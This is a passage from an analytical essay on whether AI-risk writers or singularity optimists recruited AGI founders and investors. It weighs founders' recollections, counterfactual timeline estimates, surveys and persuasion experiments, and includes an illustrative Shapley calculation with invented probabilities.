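Most of these founders did not get their interest in intelligent machines from warnings about AI. Legg, Hassabis, Altman and Brockman were already interested when they encountered the risk arguments, and Liang credits neither singularity optimists nor AI-risk writers. Amodei had read both by about 2005 but went into biology. Musk is the most likely exception, because he seems to have feared AI before he wanted to build it.

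Caution appears mainly when someone decides to start or fund a company. This could simply reflect when the books came out. Kurzweil published his main books in 1999 and 2005, when Legg was a young engineer and Amodei was a student. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when Altman ran Y Combinator and Musk was already rich. Students can respond to a book by choosing a different career, but few have the money to fund a laboratory. People who read Bostrom at eighteen are now about thirty, so their careers should begin to show whether his book could also change what readers chose to work on, as Kurzweil's did for Legg.

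Arguments seem to have influenced investors more directly than founders. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's posts, Musk listened to Hassabis over lunch, and both later invested in AGI companies. Founders of research companies usually need years of training first, which leaves more time for other influences.

Deep learning also complicates the comparison. Its success after 2012 mattered to Amodei, Brockman and Liang, and DeepMind's game-playing programs impressed Altman. The best evidence that AGI might be feasible therefore came within about two years of the most famous warning about it.

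The optimists' influence may have been as strong as that of the AI-risk writers, but the evidence for it is weaker. Much of that evidence is people's recollections of a book twenty years later, whereas Altman praised Bostrom's book in a blog post within months of its publication. A historian who trusted only documents from the time would probably overstate the AI-risk writers' influence, since few students leave a public record of what they read.

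### Why the founders' stories are hard to use

Founders describe their early reading after they know how things turned out. Legg's forecast of AGI in the 2020s seems much more plausible now than it did in 2001, so he has good reason to remember the book behind it. Someone who made an equally confident forecast that failed would have less reason to bring it up.

Founders' incentive to recall an early fear of AI has also changed. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises what Sun, a journalist, has found by interviewing AI researchers off the record. Sun thinks the leading laboratories have spent the past five years using risk-heavy messages to recruit talent and investors, but she also finds that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. A founder might therefore have exaggerated an early fear of AI in 2021 and might play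 it down in 2026.

We also hear mostly from people who succeeded. If nine out of ten AGI founders had read *Superintelligence*, that would be weak evidence of the book's influence if nine out of ten ambitious programmers interested in AI had read it too. Nobody has a list of the people who read Kurzweil or Yudkowsky and then did something else.

People discouraged by a warning are especially hard to find. Bill Joy published an essay about giving up dangerous technologies, but most people who decide against starting a company don't write about it. So the cases can show that warnings recruited particular people, but not whether warnings increased the total number of builders.

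The two effects are also hard to separate because the same text can carry both messages. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) gave AI experts short readings to see whether they would become more concerned. One reading came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future of AI. One expert, apparently responding to this reading, objected that it used "the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books", meaning the extrapolation of trends. A more sympathetic reader might have concluded that AGI was near and felt excited rather than afraid.

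Writers also influence later writers, as Vinge may have influenced Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky may have influenced Legg. If we imagine history without Vinge, we have to change Yudkowsky's career as well, but we can remove Yudkowsky and leave Vinge's essays unchanged.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) complains that Bostrom treats superintelligence as "obviously plausible" without explaining how it would arise. This is a little unfair, since Bostrom devotes a chapter to possible routes. But if many of his readers found superintelligence plausible from the start, earlier writers had probably helped persuade them.

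Science fiction may have made readers receptive to both the singularity optimists and the AI-risk writers. Grba says it has inspired several generations of engineers. Someone who grew up wanting to build a thinking machine might read Kurzweil, read Yudkowsky and found an AGI company, all because of that earlier wish. Reading these books would then be correlated with founding an AGI company even if neither book had influenced the decision.

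### A worked example

Even if we knew exactly what each founder had read, overdetermination would make it hard to divide the credit. Suppose a certain kind of ambitious programmer has the following chances of founding an AGI company. The numbers are invented.

| What the programmer has absorbed | Chance of founding a company |
|---|---|
| Neither message | 5% |
| Optimism only | 30% |
| Caution only | 20% |
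| Both messages | 35% |

For a programmer who has absorbed both messages, removing the optimism would lower the chance from 35% to 20%, a loss of 15 percentage points. Removing only the caution would lower it from 35% to 30%, a loss of 5 points. These losses add up to 20 points, but the two messages together raised the chance by 30.

The missing 10 points come from people for whom either message would have been enough. Imagine 100 of these programmers, and assume that neither message discourages anyone and that nobody needs both. Of the 35 who found companies:

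- 5 would have done it anyway.
- 15 needed the optimism.
- 5 needed the caution.
- 10 needed one of the two messages, but either would do.

The but-for test gives no credit to either message for those last ten founders. The Shapley method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, does give credit for them. It averages over the orders in which the messages might arrive:

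1. If optimism arrives first, it adds 25 points, from 5% to 30%. Caution then adds 5.
2. If caution arrives first, it adds 15 points, from 5% to 20%. Optimism then adds 15.
3. On average, optimism adds 20 points and caution adds 10, which accounts for all 30.

In this example, the method splits the ten founders equally. That may be fair, but it doesn't show what motivated any of them. Most founders probably encountered optimistic ideas about AI before the warnings, so a historian who cared about the order might give optimism 25 points and caution 5.

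The right number also depends on what it is for. Someone deciding whether to publish a warning now, when most potential founders have already heard the optimists, should care about the 5 points that caution adds to optimism. Someone assigning credit for the past might prefer the Shapley figure of 10. Torres and the blogger at try·st·imu·li could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the doomers. Torres could point to the 15 points that caution would add on its own, and the blogger could answer that it added only 5 in a world that already had Kurzweil.

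These numbers apply if the messages partly substitute for each other, but they might reinforce each other instead. A reader might want the benefits of AGI and also believe that only responsible people should build it, and might start a company only because of both beliefs. Suppose the chances with neither message and with both remain 5% and 35%, but optimism alone gives 15% and caution alone gives 10%. Removing optimism then lowers the chance by 25 points, and removing caution lowers it by 20. These reductions add up to 45 points, although the messages together raise the chance by only 30. The Shapley method assigns 17.5 points to optimism and 12.5 to caution.

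The but-for effect of caution is therefore four times as large as before, even though the first and last rows of the table haven't changed. Most of the founders had encountered both messages by the time they acted, so their cases are evidence mainly about the last row. Tallinn comes fairly close to fitting the row for caution only, Son the row for optimism only and Liang the row for neither. But we can't estimate a percentage for a row from one person, especially when we know about him because he did invest or start a company.

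Mediation would change the answer again. Suppose that, in the original table, half the programmers who heard the warning would never have heard it without the optimists, because Yudkowsky would have done something else with his life. Removing optimism would then leave half the group at 20% and half at 5%, an average of 12.5%, so the loss would rise from 15 points to 22.5.

### Guesses about a world without the risk writers

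Some members of the AI-risk community believe that the community has sped up the development of AGI. Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes, and closed it about a year and a half later. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace published some of their internal messages explaining why. According to one message, alignment ideas and the communities around them played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

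Habryka had spent years supporting these communities, so the conclusion was unwelcome to him, which makes it more likely that he was sincere. But people can overestimate their own movement's influence, even when they regret what it did. His claim rests mainly on the part the movement's members played in founding the three companies, and he does not say in the message how large the effect on timelines was.

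In the discussion below the post, one participant guessed that the community had brought AGI forward by about five years. Another saw only a 3% chance that it had done so by more than a decade, reasoning that computing would have become cheap enough within ten years for somebody to try the same things.

Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* quoted the claim approvingly and called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice. It argued that talk of doomsday would give national security officials more influence over AI, which resembles Landau-Taylor's concern about governments. This prediction could be right, but it is about the effect of warnings after 2023, so it doesn't help us estimate how many companies warnings had led people to start by then.

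A LessWrong commenter gives a much smaller estimate. The commenter guesses that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone to take their place, AI in 2025 would have been perhaps six months to a year behind, and fewer people would have worried about doom. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions slightly sped up something many people were already trying to do.

This seems reasonable for research, since AlexNet came from people neither tradition had recruited. It is less convincing for funding. Few investors would consider an AGI company in 2010, and Google, which had the researchers and the computers, hurried to release a chatbot only after OpenAI had released one. If early funding was the main obstacle, the delay could have been much longer than a year.

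But a long delay at the start might shrink later. Another commenter offers roughly this argument:

1. Video games and other industries would have kept paying for better computer chips, whatever happened to AGI companies.
2. As computing became cheaper, more people could have afforded to try training large models.
3. Sooner or later, one of them would have got good results and persuaded investors to pay for more.
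4. That person would have had better chips than OpenAI had at the same stage, and so could have advanced faster.

The commenter concludes that even a ten-year head start might bring AGI forward by less than four years. The gain depends on whether progress mainly needed computing power or a long series of ideas, each building on the last. If it mainly needed ideas, better chips can shorten the wait only by helping people have those ideas faster.

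David Manheim, who works on AI risk, imagined the alternative history in more detail in 2025. In his scenario, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. AlexNet still happens, and cloud companies start selling language models in 2021 as dull office infrastructure. The models reach the scale of GPT-3.5 in about 2025, roughly three years late. Companies then discover how capable larger models are, and hardware has improved in the meantime, so by 2028 the world has nearly caught up with ours but has done much less work on safety.

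Manheim acknowledges that a story like this is not evidence. But he has a sensible reply to people who think the technology would have arrived on schedule anyway. Solar power made little progress for a couple of decades after interest in it faded, so a feasible technology can stall for a long time if no one pushes it. He also doubts that Microsoft or Facebook would have focused on language models if they had been in charge.

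Manheim's scenario removes far more than the warnings, though. He assumes that nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction about the far future, which also removes Kurzweil's influence and much of Legg's and Hassabis's. This corresponds to the fall from 35% to 5% in the invented example. The commenter who guessed six months to a year keeps Kurzweil and Moravec and removes only the risk writers, which corresponds to the fall from 35% to 30%. Manheim's longer delay is therefore unsurprising. Habryka's claim covers a different set of causes, since it includes the community's members and contacts as well as its ideas.

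Even an accurate estimate of the delay would not measure recruitment. Warnings might have persuaded many people to work on AGI without speeding it up much, if others would soon have done the same work. A single introduction to Thiel might have sped it up without persuading anyone that AGI was worth building.

### Evidence from dates and surveys

The most useful evidence so far is what people wrote before they knew how their careers would turn out, such as Altman's blog posts and the old mailing lists. Historians could use these sources more systematically by identifying everyone who posted regularly to the Extropians' list or SL4 in 2001, recording which parts of the prize message each person accepted, and tracing what each did over the next twenty years. This sample would avoid the bias towards success because it would include people who went into unrelated careers such as accounting.

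This would still leave the problem that people who join a mailing list about the singularity are already interested in it. Private letters might help, since people are often more candid in them, but founders would have to agree to share them.

Surveys of laboratory staff could reach people who never wrote anything in public. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) is a useful small-scale model. Dillon and a colleague interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading and found that it affected career choice, among other things. One researcher named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics. Dillon also found that people rarely build a thing because of a particular story, and that accounts of such direct influence often turn out to be myths. But she interviewed only people who had become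 AI researchers, so she couldn't compare them with Asimov readers who hadn't.

Surveys by people in AI safety have a similar limitation. A team at the funder Coefficient Giving has studied what influenced people who now work on AI risk, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that earlier efforts to build the field had large effects on them. A comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* mentions another survey, in which 70 people said which arguments about AI risk had persuaded them. Neither survey can show how many people went into building more powerful AI because of the same arguments.

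Laboratory staff might answer such questions if they trusted the survey. AIWI, an organisation that studies how AI staff raise concerns, has invited employees of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to take an anonymous survey about concerns and disclosure. A similar survey could ask what each person had read before entering the field, when they read it and what other job they had been considering. It should also include people who turned down offers from the same companies.

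Sun's interviews suggest some answers the survey should allow for. Researchers told her they expected AI to cure diseases and create abundance, that somebody would build superintelligence anyway, or that they wanted a financial stake in the future for their families. A questionnaire that offered only Kurzweil and Bostrom as answers would miss the last reason.

Another approach would compare what people did before and after *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and *Superintelligence* in 2014. If the books recruited people, more should have started AGI companies or applied to study AI soon afterwards. But deep learning was taking off in 2014 and Google had just bought DeepMind, so an increase then might not be due to *Superintelligence*. In 2005, AI worked so badly that even someone Kurzweil had convinced might have put off acting, so his book could have persuaded people without an immediate increase.

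Kurzweil's book offers a partial way around this, because he promoted genetics and nanotechnology as well as AI. Researchers could check whether interest in all three rose after 2005. Progress in AI would not easily explain a rise in all three. But there have been very few AGI companies, so this comparison would work better for students' choices than for founders' decisions.

### What experiments have measured

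An experiment could separate the effects of the two messages by assigning people to read one, both or neither. Several research teams have tested messages about AI risk, but they report results for opinions and public support, not for decisions to build AGI.

In the largest of these studies, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about threats to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias, or five about benefits. A control group read none.

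The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms, which was the effect Hoes and Gilardi had set out to test. The three experiments measured 19 outcomes, including support for regulation, willingness to sign a petition and how powerful people thought AI was. None was about building AI, joining an AI company or investing in one.

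Belief in AI's power is at least part of the prize message, so the study could be a good starting point for research on recruitment. But its design would need one more group, which would read about both the benefits and the existential threats. Nobody in the study read about both, so the results can't show whether those messages reinforce each other.

Field tested people who more closely resemble the founders. He surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each to read a passage by Aschenbrenner, Bill Joy or the AI researcher Stuart Russell, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Before and after the reading, he asked how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

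This is weak evidence that experts are hard to persuade, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per group. If the outcome had been a yes-or-no choice, a study with groups of that size would reliably detect only a very large change, such as a rise from 20% to nearly 60%. Field's rating scales are more sensitive, but he could still easily have missed an effect large enough to matter.

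In-person persuasion may work better, at least on newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's institute, spoke about extinction and took questions. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk rose from about 51% to 57%. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

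There was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Still, a first encounter with an argument plausibly matters most. If so, the risk arguments may have had more effect on Tallinn when he first read Yudkowsky than on Amodei by the time he left OpenAI.

Not every warning moves people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The researchers were studying how to mobilise public pressure for regulation, so the result doesn't show whether existential risk would attract an ambitious engineer. They also note that people in AI safety, including themselves, did respond to warnings of mortal danger, and they think this makes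 the community unusual. The founders may be unusual in the same way.

Researchers can also use frightening articles to check whether an experiment is sensitive enough. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) mainly studies whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. It adds a "Doomsday" group to test whether a single reading session can produce any detectable change.

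### An experiment on recruitment

In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. One would read about the promise of AGI, one about its danger, one about both and one about something unrelated. The researchers would then offer everyone a real choice, such as whether to apply for a course in building advanced AI, and follow their careers for several years.

Suppose 20% of the unrelated-reading group would apply, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need this many people in each group:

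n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

That is about 4,360 people altogether. To find out whether the two messages reinforce each other by 5 points, the researchers would need roughly twice as many.

Far fewer people found a company than apply for a course. If one reader in 10,000 would found one, and a text raised that chance by a quarter, the same calculation would require about 2.8 million people per group. The researchers would therefore have to measure something more common, such as course applications, and hope that whatever makes people apply also makes a few of them start companies.

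They would also have to find suitable readers. Members of the public are easy to recruit for online experiments, but very few could raise money for an AI laboratory. Start-up applicants and machine learning students would be more useful, but much harder to recruit in large numbers. AI companies could run part of the test by varying whether their job advertisements stress the benefits of AGI, its dangers or both. Researchers who think AGI is dangerous might hesitate to run these experiments, because if the texts had the expected effect, they would lead some participants to help build it.

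No experiment could now repeat the conditions in which Legg read Kurzweil, because both messages have spread so widely that researchers would find few promising engineers who have heard neither. Only one of the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares matched had heard nothing about the risk arguments before, though these people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.
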